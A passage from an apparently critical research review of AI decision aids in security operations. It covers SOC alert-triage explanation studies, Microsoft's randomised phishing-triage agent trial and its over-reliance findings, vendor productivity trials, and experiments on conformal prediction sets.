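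A bigger problem is that the paper reports neither the AI's error rate nor people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of alerts and a person working alone is right about 60%, including on the alerts the AI gets wrong. If she accepts 20% of the AI's verdicts without checking and judges the rest herself, she will be right 66% of the time. Accepting 75% raises her accuracy to 82.5%. This gain of 16.5 percentage points is about the gap between the confidence bar and the hybrid, but it comes from checking less, and the share of the AI's errors that she catches falls from 48% to 15%.

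The trust ratings can't rule out that people simply accepted more verdicts from a good system. Trust and accuracy would then rise together across the four formats, as they did. Rajhans calls the ratings "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire about trust in automation, and a single average per format can't show whether people trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. Rajhans does report that some novices accepted the written rationales uncritically, as the work of Bansal and colleagues would suggest. The study doesn't report accuracy separately for analysts and students, so the size of this effect is unknown.

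The results for counterfactuals can also be read more favourably. A statement that the alert depends on a threat list gives the analyst something to verify, and participants spent an average of 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting these panels. The hybrid's success is harder to explain, since it combined the two formats that did worst on their own. Having to click for the rationale may have made people read it more deliberately, as a mild version of the obstacles that Buçinca and colleagues tested. But the formats also contained different information. A participant who learned that an address was on a threat list might have done just as well if the same fact had appeared in a rationale.

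The task was much quicker than real triage. Participants took about 20 seconds per alert, while analysts in the SherAgent study needed 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity one. Counterfactuals would take only 15 minutes longer than rationales over 200 alerts, but the experiment left out most of the work of looking things up. The harmless events were synthetic, while the threats came from patterns in internal threat intelligence, so participants may have learned to recognise the artificial ones. Rajhans, the sole author, is a senior manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks and describes the resulting guidelines as preliminary. The accuracy figures seem preliminary to me too.

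### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Singh and colleagues tried an assistant, ContextBuddy, that doesn't recommend an answer. It chooses which data about an alert the analyst should look at, and the analyst decides what kind of traffic it is. This follows an approach called evaluative AI, in which the machine presents evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the conclusion to the person. Because the analyst has no verdict to accept automatically, she has to weigh the evidence herself.

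The developers had no records of real investigations to train ContextBuddy on, so they trained software agents to stand in for analysts. An agent received a few basic facts about a network connection and could request further groups of features, such as packet counts or payload sizes. A classifier then labelled the connection from the features the agent had collected. The agent earned rewards for correct and confident labels, and lost points for each request. ContextBuddy learned to imitate the agents' requests, so it learned which features help a classifier, but experienced analysts may well look for different evidence.

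In the user study, 13 people sorted alerts into six classes: two kinds of harmless traffic and four kinds of attack. Only one participant had ever used an intrusion detection system. They saw each feature's typical values in past data and SHAP values for and against each class. In one condition they had all the features, in another only those ContextBuddy had selected, and in the last they could add features to its selection. Each condition had four alerts, two of which the classifier had mislabelled. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people who answered correctly.

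| | All features | Selected features | Selection plus own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, classifier right | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Harmless, classifier right | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| False alarm | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Missed attack | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| All alerts | 34 of 52 | 45 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |

ContextBuddy's selection raised accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the paper reports that people also took 24% less time. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from the false alarm, which each person saw only once per condition. The accuracy gain is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on very few alerts.

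With the selected features, correct answers across the two misclassified alerts rose from 11 to 19 out of 26. Some participants may have answered correctly because the evidence now pointed to the right class, without noticing the classifier's error. The classifier can give a different answer when it receives fewer features. Working alone with its own selection, ContextBuddy was right about all three missed attacks in the study and one of the three false alarms.

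Leaving out the recommendation doesn't prevent people from following the classifier in this way. SHAP values add up to the classifier's score relative to a baseline, so a summary of the evidence for each class largely reveals which class the classifier scored highest. For the two false alarms in the main comparison, the classifier gave password guessing probabilities of 0.39 and 0.40, and background traffic, the correct class, 0.38 and 0.33. Although the probabilities were close, none of the 13 people who had all the features chose the correct class.

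The study also can't show whether SHAP explanations help. People who saw all the features evidently had explanations too, since they rated their use of them at 4.1 out of 5. The study mainly compares more information with less, and even that comparison is confounded because choosing different features also changes the classifier and its SHAP values. Separating the effects would take at least one group that saw the selected features without SHAP values.

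Accuracy fell back to 65.4% when people could add features to the selection. The extra data might have distracted these novices, who said the full and selected sets sometimes seemed to support different answers. But this condition always came last and had its own set of alerts, so tiredness or harder alerts could also explain the drop.

The researchers removed the source and destination addresses from the data so that the classifier wouldn't rely on particular machines. That is sensible for training, but it meant that participants couldn't look up the machines the way a SOC analyst would. Participants rated their use of their own knowledge at about 2 out of 5. The experiment therefore left out knowledge of the organisation, which is what makes a human check most worthwhile.

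### Which predictions the security studies test

Neither study tests the main finding of Bansal and colleagues, that explanations make people accept wrong advice as well as right advice. A test would need to show some participants a verdict alone and others the same verdict with an explanation, and report results separately for the cases where the AI was wrong. Rajhans had no group that saw only the verdict, and participants in the ContextBuddy study never received a verdict.

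The effect of making people decide first is also untested on these alerts. Rajhans recorded first judgements in all four formats, so there was no comparison group without them. ContextBuddy withheld its recommendation from everyone. People decided faster with it, which fits the idea of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people do better when checking takes less effort, but the researchers didn't vary that effort separately from the evidence. The counterfactuals in Rajhans's study come closest to testing Fok and Weld's argument, since at least some of them named a fact that an analyst could verify, but the study didn't record whether verifying that fact led people to the right answer.

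Studies with working analysts could fill these gaps, but few exist. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from production or the field. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners on how to present a system's confidence, but defers it to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval. Apart from a larger randomised trial on phishing, the evidence on how people use these aids for security alerts comes mostly from small groups and simulated tasks.

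In a field study, Moosmann and colleagues asked analysts to explain their decisions on real alarms, which shows that a more realistic test is possible. They had searched 257 research documents and found that few addressed whether analysts can justify their decisions. Their study didn't compare explanation formats, but its method would suit such a comparison. Analysts could judge the same alarms with and without an explanation, including some alarms on which the AI's verdict was wrong, with access to the asset database they use at work. Asking for their reasons would help to distinguish analysts who found the cause of an alarm from those who just agreed with the AI.

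## A randomised trial of AI-assisted phishing triage

Many companies ask their staff to report suspicious emails. Someone in the SOC must then decide which are phishing, meaning attempts to trick the recipient into giving away a password or opening malware. Microsoft sells an AI agent for this job, which uses a language model to label each reported email malicious or non-malicious and write a short rationale.

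In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's phishing triage agent with 167 external security analysts. The trial was much larger than the studies of explanation formats and used real emails. Some of the agent's verdicts were wrong, so the trial can also show how often analysts caught its errors. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

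### Control, blind and aware analysts

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them (about 12%) malicious and the rest harmless. Each analyst had to label a queue of 25 emails, five of them malicious, and could not go back to change an answer. Each email came with a folder containing a screenshot, the text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages, and attachments made safe to open.

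The trial randomly assigned analysts to one of three arms. The 52 analysts in the control arm saw their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 59 in the blind arm saw the five emails the agent considered malicious first, but did not know that an AI had sorted the queue. The 56 in the aware arm saw the same order, with the agent's verdict on the main screen, and could read its rationale in a text file in the folder. Bono told this group that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of non-malicious ones were correct.

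Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Those who made an honest effort received between $35 and $85, depending on how they ranked on both points and speed.

### Wrong verdicts with plausible reasons

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create errors, as Carragher and Hancock did with face pairs. He reversed the verdicts on ten malicious emails and five harmless ones, and replaced each rationale with one that suited the false verdict. For example, he gave a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He made sure no detail in the new rationale obviously contradicted the email.

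Each queue contained one wrongly cleared threat and one wrongly flagged harmless email. Four of the five malicious verdicts and 19 of the 20 non-malicious ones were therefore correct, which matches the accuracy the aware analysts had been told.

Analysts would not find these errors by reading the rationale alone. In a genuine example, the agent cleared a newsletter because the sender's domain, branding and unsubscribe options fitted a professional mailing. An analyst can check all three in the folder, but a careful forger can copy the branding and add an unsubscribe link, so only the domain would be much use as evidence. The rationales for the agent's natural mistakes might also be more or less convincing than these borrowed ones.

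### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

The paper's main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes a protocol Bono calls resolve-benign, in which the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and analysts review only the rest. The aware analysts actually reviewed every email, so he combined their answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

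The size of the gain depends on the base rate $p$ and the agent's precision $\pi$, the share of flagged emails that are malicious. It also depends on the share of threats that analysts recognise, $a$ for aware analysts reviewing flagged emails and $r$ for the control arm, and on the average time per email, $T$. The paper's formulas can be rearranged as

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\pi}{p}\times\frac{a}{r}\times\frac{T_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{aware}}}.$$

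The first fraction does not depend on any change in how analysts work. If 12% of emails are malicious and the agent is always right, a flagged email is about 8.5 times as likely to be malicious as a random one, so analysts who worked as before would find about 8.5 times as many threats per minute. The reported gain is smaller because aware analysts spent longer on flagged emails. The paper's pessimistic assumptions are that 20% of all emails and 80% of flagged emails are malicious, and that the agent flags 80% of the threats. The first fraction is then 4, and the reported gain is 3.1.

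Bono used the blind arm to estimate how much each source contributed to the gain. Depending on the assumptions, 78–87% came from not reviewing the emails the agent cleared, and 13–22% from the verdicts and explanations. The range for the first share is slightly narrower in the paper's text than in its table. Aware analysts who reviewed the whole queue were 11% faster than the control arm, but the difference was not significant.

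The paper's table gives times in seconds, but they are almost certainly minutes. In the aware arm, it lists 2.8 for a malicious email, 1.8 for a harmless one and 50.5 for the whole set. Two seconds is too short to open a folder and examine an email. Five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50, so the last figure is the total for a queue.

On this reading, aware analysts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control arm. Microsoft's *Security Copilot*, a marketing e-book, nevertheless described the trial's result as "550% faster malicious email detection". Analysts found more threats per minute because they had fewer harmless emails to read, even though they spent longer on each threat.

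Bono interprets the extra time as a sign that analysts focused on the dangerous emails. However, the flagged emails always came first, when analysts were still getting used to the task, while the control arm's malicious emails were spread throughout the queue. The blind arm's times could show how much the order alone slowed analysts down, but the paper doesn't report them.

### Analysts checked alarms better than clearances

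The next table shows how the aware analysts responded to each kind of verdict. Analysts in the control arm saw no verdicts, so their column shows how they judged the same kinds of email unaided.

| | Aware (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat correctly flagged: analyst says malicious | 88 | 82 |
| Harmless email correctly cleared: analyst says harmless | 86 | 65 |
| Harmless email wrongly flagged: analyst says malicious | 54 | 48 |
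| Threat wrongly cleared: analyst says harmless | 46 | 17 |

When the agent raised a false alarm, analysts who had seen its verdict made the same mistake only slightly more often than analysts who had not, and the difference was not significant. When the agent cleared a real threat, analysts who had seen the verdict missed the threat nearly three times as often as those who had not. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use security tools, makes the usual distinction between errors of commission, which come from following wrong advice, and errors of omission, which come from missing what the aid did not flag. A wrong clearance causes both at once, because the analyst misses the threat by following the advice.

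This is how one trial can support both "no rubber-stamping" and strong over-reliance. The abstract claims only that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The discussion extends the claim to the agent's verdicts in general, which the last row of the table contradicts. Even the narrower claim doesn't mean analysts were good at catching false alarms, since they accepted more than half of them. The control arm did almost as badly, probably because the five harmless emails chosen for these cases looked suspicious.

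The samples are also small. Each analyst saw one wrong alarm and one wrong clearance, so each percentage for a wrong verdict is based on 56 answers in the aware arm and 52 in the control arm. By a rough calculation, the 6-point difference for wrong alarms has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true effect could be as large as 25 points. The effect for wrong clearances is 23 points larger than the effect for wrong alarms, but that gap has a margin of error of about 25 points. The trial therefore gives good evidence that analysts over-rely on clearances, but weaker evidence that alarms are different.

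The criterion and sensitivity measures from the face-matching studies also apply here, with "malicious" in place of "same". For emails the agent cleared, the group averages imply a criterion of −0.28 in the control arm and 0.49 in the aware arm, and sensitivities of 1.34 and 1.18. Analysts who saw a clearance needed much more evidence before they called an email malicious, but were only slightly worse at telling threats from harmless emails. For flagged emails, the criterion moved less, from −0.43 in the control arm to −0.64 in the aware arm.

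Part of the asymmetry may be sensible. Analysts knew that clearances were right 95% of the time and alarms only 80%. Under the scoring rule, calling an email malicious gives the higher expected score if the chance that it is malicious exceeds 20%, so an analyst needs fairly strong evidence to overrule a clearance. Someone who accepted every verdict without opening a folder would have earned 35 of the 40 available points. The aware arm's answers earned about 33 on average, and the control arm's about 29.

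A clearance is probably also harder to check than a malicious verdict. In the paper's example of a malicious verdict, the rationale mentions a link to a suspicious domain, which the analyst can look up. The rationale for a clearance is mostly a statement that the agent found nothing wrong, and the analyst has to search the whole email to refute it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI help and were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

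The order of the queue could also explain this. In the aware arm, the wrongly cleared threat always came after the first five emails and among 19 harmless ones. Analysts may have been tired or stopped expecting threats by then. The blind arm saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its error rates would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

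### Should analysts stop reviewing cleared emails?

Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, because they would probably agree with it. The table below uses the published rates to compare this approach with other ways of dividing the work. It covers 100 of the trial's queues, containing 500 malicious and 2,000 harmless emails in total, and assumes the agent makes the planted errors.

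| | Threats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 400 | 100 |
| Agent, with analysts reviewing only flagged emails | 352 | 54 |
| Agent, with analysts reviewing every email | 406 | 320 |
| Analysts without the agent | 411 | 713 |

Under the resolve-benign protocol, nobody can catch a threat that the agent clears. If the agent flags 80% of threats, even perfect analysts would catch only 80%. These analysts confirmed 88% of the threats they saw, so they would catch about 70% of all threats. The paper reports that unaided analysts in the control arm caught 79% on average, slightly below the figure in the table. The agent would have to flag about 90% of threats to match them.

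The paper treats the drop in the share of threats caught, from 79% to 70%, as no loss of protection because it was not statistically significant. After adjusting for experience, the estimated loss was four percentage points. But one of the paper's research questions was whether the share would stay within a narrow band, such as three points either way. The estimate falls outside that band, and it is uncertain enough that the true loss could be ten points or more.

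Analysts also caught 54 of the 100 threats that the agent had cleared, so their agreement with it was far from automatic. The workload is a better argument for the protocol. Reviewing 2,000 cleared emails at 1.8 minutes each takes 60 hours, or about 67 minutes for each additional threat found, and produces 266 more false alarms. A SOC might reasonably spend that time elsewhere, unless each missed threat was likely to do harm worth much more than an hour of an analyst's time. If threats were rarer than in the trial, each one would take longer to find.

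The table also casts doubt on the review that the protocol keeps. When analysts checked the flagged emails, they removed 46 false alarms but dismissed 48 real threats. The trial's scoring values a threat four times as highly as a harmless email, so by that measure the check did more harm than good. As with the accurate face-matching systems, people made the results considerably worse by overruling correct verdicts. The review has other uses in a real SOC, where someone still has to open a flagged email to find out who clicked on the link.

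Under the same scoring, relying on clearances looks better than it does from the miss rates alone. Compared with the control arm, aware analysts made 399 fewer false alarms on the cleared emails and missed 29 more threats. That trade is worthwhile unless a missed threat does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a stolen administrator password could easily do far more.

The paper compares reviewing all the cleared emails with reviewing none, but a SOC could also mix a random sample of them into the analysts' queue without showing the verdicts. The control arm, which had no verdicts, caught 83% of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared. Reviewing a hundred sampled emails would take about four hours at the control arm's pace and would let the SOC estimate how many threats the agent misses. Otherwise, the SOC would learn of missed threats only when an attack came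 to light. Another option is to let the system close alerts automatically only under a stated statistical limit on missed threats.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent works much as the trial recommends. It closes reports it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst. Analysts can find and correct the closed cases, and the agent can store the corrections for use on similar emails. But if analysts rarely look at closed cases, most of their corrections will be for harmless emails that the agent classified as malicious, and it will learn little about the threats it misses.

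Microsoft has since extended the agent, in preview, to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, including attempts to guess passwords across many accounts. It closes apparent false alarms here too, and Microsoft's documentation cites improvements in "controlled evaluations". The randomised trial tested only phishing emails, so it can't show how often the agent would wrongly clear a compromised account or how well an analyst would catch the error.

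### What the trial can't separate

The aware arm received verdicts, rationales and accuracy figures together, and no group saw the verdict alone. The false rationales may have caused much of the over-reliance, or the word "non-malicious" may have been enough. The paper's abstract credits the "verdict explanations" with part of the efficiency gain, but the design can't show that the explanations helped. The paper also doesn't report how many analysts opened the rationale file.

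All the results on threats come from 11 emails. Having a hundred analysts read the same few phishing messages shows more about those messages than about phishing in general, and attackers choose their wording to avoid whatever analysts have learned to notice. The analysts also came from outside Microsoft, so they wouldn't have known which suppliers the company uses or what its internal notices look like. An in-house analyst could use that knowledge to catch some of the agent's errors.

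### Studies of other AI assistants

Microsoft's earlier trials mostly measured productivity. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave half of their participants Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents and analyses scripts. Among 147 professionals, those with Copilot scored 7% higher on multiple-choice questions and were 23% faster overall at the same accuracy, though 26% slower on one task. Among 149 novices, those with Copilot scored 35% higher.

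Participants also wrote a summary of an incident. Professionals with Copilot included an average of 6.95 of 15 key facts, and those without it included 4.67. The Copilot group could paste in the tool's own summary, and the language model that graded the summaries was not instructed to check for unsupported claims. Someone who pasted the summary without reading it could therefore score well, and an invented detail would not lower the score for content. Ndichu and colleagues describe the study as a vendor's unblinded evaluation of its own product, without peer review or independent replication.

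Two later trials tested administrators, who manage user accounts and devices. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that administrators using Copilot were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, reported 48% higher accuracy and a 43% time saving among 162 administrators. They acknowledge that they did not measure over-reliance. Their largest gain, 204%, was in finding missing security policies, where the average score rose from 0.15 to a still low 0.46 out of 1.

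*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), a Microsoft study of data from customers' own operations, found that organisations took 30% less time on average to resolve incidents three months after adopting Copilot. These organisations had chosen to adopt it, so other improvements they made around the same time could explain some of the difference.

Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) also found in *Generative AI in Live Operations* that adopters were less likely to reopen closed incidents, but they too caution that unmeasured differences prevent a causal conclusion. The marketing e-book presents the 68% drop in reopenings as evidence of fewer mistakes, but the rate would also fall if staff trusted Copilot's conclusions and checked less, because they reopen an incident only when someone notices a problem.

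Another vendor, Dropzone AI, worked with an industry association on a benchmark published by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). Analysts using the vendor's assistant finished two investigations 45% and 61% faster. Accounts of their accuracy differ. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports 85% with the assistant and 63% without it for one scenario, while Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports 85% with it and 81% without it for the second scenario. The two sources may use different measures, but the size of the accuracy gain is unclear.

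No independent randomised trial of a triage agent seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest independent work is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study in which researchers spent about fourteen months in a university's SOC and built an AI companion for its analysts, most of whom were students. The analysts used it on live tickets, and their triage relied partly on local knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. The outside analysts in Bono's trial could not have had such knowledge of Microsoft.

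*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC staff in several organisations, found that staff saw over-reliance on language models as a central concern.

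## Giving people conformal prediction sets: the experiments

A single verdict gives the analyst one answer to accept or reject, and in Microsoft's trial, analysts accepted nearly half of the wrong clearances. A conformal prediction set might help by showing which other labels the model couldn't rule out, or it might only give the analyst more to read. Researchers have tested this by comparing how people perform with sets, with a single answer, with lists of fixed length and with no help. Most participants were members of the public labelling photographs.

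### Sets against a list of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an everyday object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a company or a politician. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. Everyone could still choose any label.

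To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the list of three missed the true label on the calibration data, then used that figure as the error rate for the sets. The two displays should therefore contain the true label about equally often. The main difference is that a set contains fewer labels when the model is more confident.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
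| Labels to choose from | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Model's top answer correct (%) | 83.3 | 67.2 | 91.1 |
| List of three contains the truth (%) | 95.0 | 94.4 | 98.3 |
| Set contains the truth (%) | 94.1 | 91.8 | 98.2 |
| Average number of labels in a set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |

People with sets were more accurate than people with lists of three on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists. The differences were between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations, which researchers usually call medium-sized. Cresswell and colleagues replaced one planned dataset, which turned out to contain many non-English sentences, and used a simpler statistical test than planned. They also used one-sided tests for accuracy, which make significance easier to reach, but all three reported p-values stay below 0.05 when doubled.

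Sets did not reliably save time. People with sets were significantly faster than both other groups on the names task, but no other difference in speed was significant.

The sets helped most when they contained a single label. When the researchers used a less efficient procedure on the emotion task, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels and accuracy fell to 56.9%, largely because fewer sets had only one label. A set with one label looks much like a single answer from the model. No group in the trial saw only the model's top answer, so the results show that sets are better than a list of three, but not that they are better than a single answer. On emotions and names, the model alone was more accurate than the people it helped.

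Choosing from a set was also difficult. The sets contained the true emotion for about 92% of comments, but people chose it for only 59%, so they must have picked a different emotion more than a third of the time when the set included the true one.

People chose a label from the set 95% of the time on objects, 92% on emotions and 99% on names, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of the sets helps people see when to trust them. The match in overall rates is weak evidence for this, because people could have chosen labels outside the set in the wrong cases. CASRA's baggage screeners, for example, rejected about the right share of bags with alarms, but often the wrong bags.

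In the emotion task, participants saw "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels. This wording applies the average rate to one particular set, the misreading that Hullman and colleagues warn against. A participant would have seen the same 92% whether the set had one label or four.

### When a single answer with a score works better

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did compare prediction sets with a single answer. They recruited 600 people and gave each person either no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a 95% target. The top answer and the top ten came with confidence scores, but the set did not. Each person labelled 16 photographs and had a search tool for finding labels among the 1,000 possible ones. The researchers had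 distorted 12 of the photographs with effects such as heavy blur, snow or frost, which were absent from the calibration images.

Across all images, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with a set. Results differed greatly between easy and hard images. On distorted images that the model still found easy, accuracy was about 90% with the top answer, 86% with the top ten and 80% with a set, although all three displays contained the true label for each of these images. Half of the images had sets averaging 28 labels, so people may have done worse with sets partly because they had more to read. Another likely cause is that the sets were shown without scores, since a person who sees a high score beside the first label has less reason to consider the rest.

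Sets did better on distorted images that the model found hard. The table groups these images by set size and shows how often people were right. The figures in brackets show how often the display contained the true label.

| | Smaller sets (average 30 labels) | Larger sets (average 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer with score | 16.9% (0%) | 40.9% (10%) |
| Top ten with scores | 36.3% (60%) | 30.1% (20%) |
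| Conformal set | 45.1% (90%) | 51.1% (90%) |

The top answer was wrong for every image in the first column, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help. People who saw sets did best on those images. In the second column, people did about as well with a set of 91 labels as they did without help, so the set's main advantage was that it didn't make them do worse, as the other displays did.

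The sets did better than the top ten in this table, probably because they contained the true label more often, whereas Cresswell and colleagues kept coverage nearly equal. Each column is also based on only ten images. Although the distortions broke the assumption behind the guarantee, the sets grew enough to keep the true label in nine out of ten cases. The experiment therefore shows how people use sets when the model struggles, but not what happens when coverage fails, the subject of the next section.

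On hard images without distortion, people were right 74% of the time when shown sets averaging eight labels, 65% when shown the top ten labels, and 56% when shown the top answer, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. With sets averaging about 52 labels, accuracy was only 53%.

Participants didn't seem to notice which display helped them most. To use their display again, they would pay an average of $1.78 for sets and $1.84 for the top ten, although sets had earned people slightly more money. An earlier paper, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), found that people trusted sets more than a single answer and considered them more useful. But Zhang and colleagues point out that its groups of 15 people were too small to reveal a difference in accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues add that the researchers picked the images by hand, favouring cases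 where the top answer was wrong or the sets were small.

Babbar and colleagues also proposed passing some items straight to a person. This keeps the sets for the remaining items short, but the person has to judge more items without help.

### Making people choose from the set

In all of these experiments, people could ignore the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested the effect of removing that option. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. In the strict version, participants had to choose a label from the set unless it was empty. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and choose any label.

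People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier alone 84.8%. The strict version gave more accurate answers than the lenient one at every error rate that produced competitive results. People can benefit from the lenient version only if they recognise when the set is wrong, which the face-matching experiments showed is difficult.

The strict version also has an obvious cost. Suppose a person working alone would label 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and the set contains the true label for 950. If she must choose from the set, she will get the other 50 wrong, whatever she knows about them. If $r$ is the share of the 950 that she gets right, she beats her own 80% only if

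$$0.95\times r>0.80,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r>0.842.$$

How hard this is depends on which items the sets miss. If she would have got all 50 of those wrong anyway, she was already right on 800 of the other 950, and any improvement on them puts her ahead. If the misses are unrelated to her own mistakes, she would have been right on 40 of the 50 and now gets all of them wrong. She would have been right on 760 of the other 950, so the sets have to correct more than 40 of her 190 mistakes there to put her ahead.

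A set corrects a mistake most directly by leaving out the wrong label she would have chosen. Suppose it does this for half of the 190 items, and she then guesses among the labels in the set. With two labels in each set, she would get about 48 of these 95 items right, and her overall accuracy would be roughly 81%. With four labels, she would get about 24 right, and her overall accuracy would be 78%, which is lower than if she had worked alone. She could probably do better than guess, but the set might also make her doubt answers that were right.

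A participant who is allowed to answer outside the set can get some of the 40 items right whose sets omit the correct answer, but she can also reject a set that contains it. Participants did better under the strict version, which suggests that leaving the set caused more errors than it prevented.

The best error rate depends on the people as well as the model, because a lower rate puts the truth in more sets but makes the sets longer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez propose a way to find it while people work. With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible thresholds, and the system starts with the middle one. If a person picks the right label, the method assumes that she would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. Any smaller set without it would have led to an error. If she picks a wrong label, similar reasoning settles the outcome for either all the larger sets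 or all the smaller ones. Each answer therefore covers about half of the remaining thresholds, so seven answers can cover all 120.

This works only if the system learns the true label soon after each answer. A SOC often can't provide the label that quickly, because investigating a real attack can take weeks.

### Limiting the harm from a forced choice

In the worked example, the person loses 40 items that she would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. If $\hat Y$ is the person's unaided answer, $Y$ the true label and $C(X)$ the set, the average harm is

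$$H=P\bigl(\hat Y=Y\ \text{and}\ Y\notin C(X)\bigr),$$

which is 4% in the example.

The formula, like the search for the best error rate, assumes that removing wrong labels never makes a person miss the right one. No experiment can confirm this for an individual, because a person can judge an item for the first time only once. The photograph study supported a weaker version, which holds only on average. People were more likely to be right with smaller sets that still contained the right label, except when the images were very easy. If researchers assume only the weaker version, they can put lower and upper bounds on the harm, but these are often far apart.

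An organisation can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system, because the formula uses only people's unaided answers, the true labels and the sets they would have seen. It can then use conformal risk control to choose a threshold that keeps the average harm within a limit. With 999 past decisions and a limit of 1%, this method allows at most nine cases in which the person was right and the set would have excluded the true label, because $(9+1)/1{,}000=0.01$.

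Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs and found that every threshold that removed labels caused some harm. A 1% limit on harm ruled out the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. For one dataset they used a statistical model to estimate how accurate people would be with prediction sets, but for another they had data on choices people actually made from sets, which showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm.

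The trade-off matters in a SOC because the main reason to have a person check detections is that she may have information the detector lacks. For example, an analyst may recognise the company's own vulnerability scanner as the source of an alert. If the prediction set is {attack} and she has to choose from it, she can't use that knowledge.

### What a set leaves out

Hullman and colleagues question whether a prediction set gives people the information they need to decide. Coverage describes a long run of cases, but the analyst has to act on one alert. If a missed threat leads to 20 hours of work and a check takes four, the check is worthwhile when the probability of a threat is above 20%, but a set doesn't give her that probability.

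Suppose a two-class detector has a threshold of 0.90 for both labels. Every alert with a threat probability between 0.10 and 0.90 then gets the set {benign, threat}. Alerts at 0.12 and 0.85 look identical, although only the second is worth checking. This assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 12% of the alerts rated 0.12 are threats.

The best way to use a set is also unclear. Three sensible analysts could read {benign, threat} differently:

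- One divides the probability equally between the labels, arrives at 50% and checks the alert.
- Another knows that about 9% of alerts are real, sees nothing in the set to change that figure and closes the alert.
- The third wants to avoid the worst outcome, so she treats every alert with "threat" in its set as a threat.

Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that the third approach is best for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit the worst-case loss. In a SOC, following that approach could mean investigating most of the queue. People also differed in how they used sets in the image-labelling experiment. About 39% of those given sets said they read the labels before judging them against the image, while 23% said they formed their own idea first and then looked for it in the set.

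Calibrated probabilities have problems too. The number of examples needed to calibrate them grows exponentially with the number of labels, so perfect calibration is unrealistic for 1,000 kinds of object. This is much less of an obstacle with two labels, so the case for prediction sets is weakest for detectors that only separate threats from harmless items. Calibrated probabilities also reflect only the information in the model's input. If that input leaves out where an alert came from, alerts rated 0.60 may be real 60% of the time overall but almost never when they come from the company's own scanner.

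None of these experiments compared sets with calibrated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but they showed the model's original scores, which were unreliable for hard, distorted images. Their results therefore can't show whether people would do better with a set or with a reliable score.

### Why a set might still help

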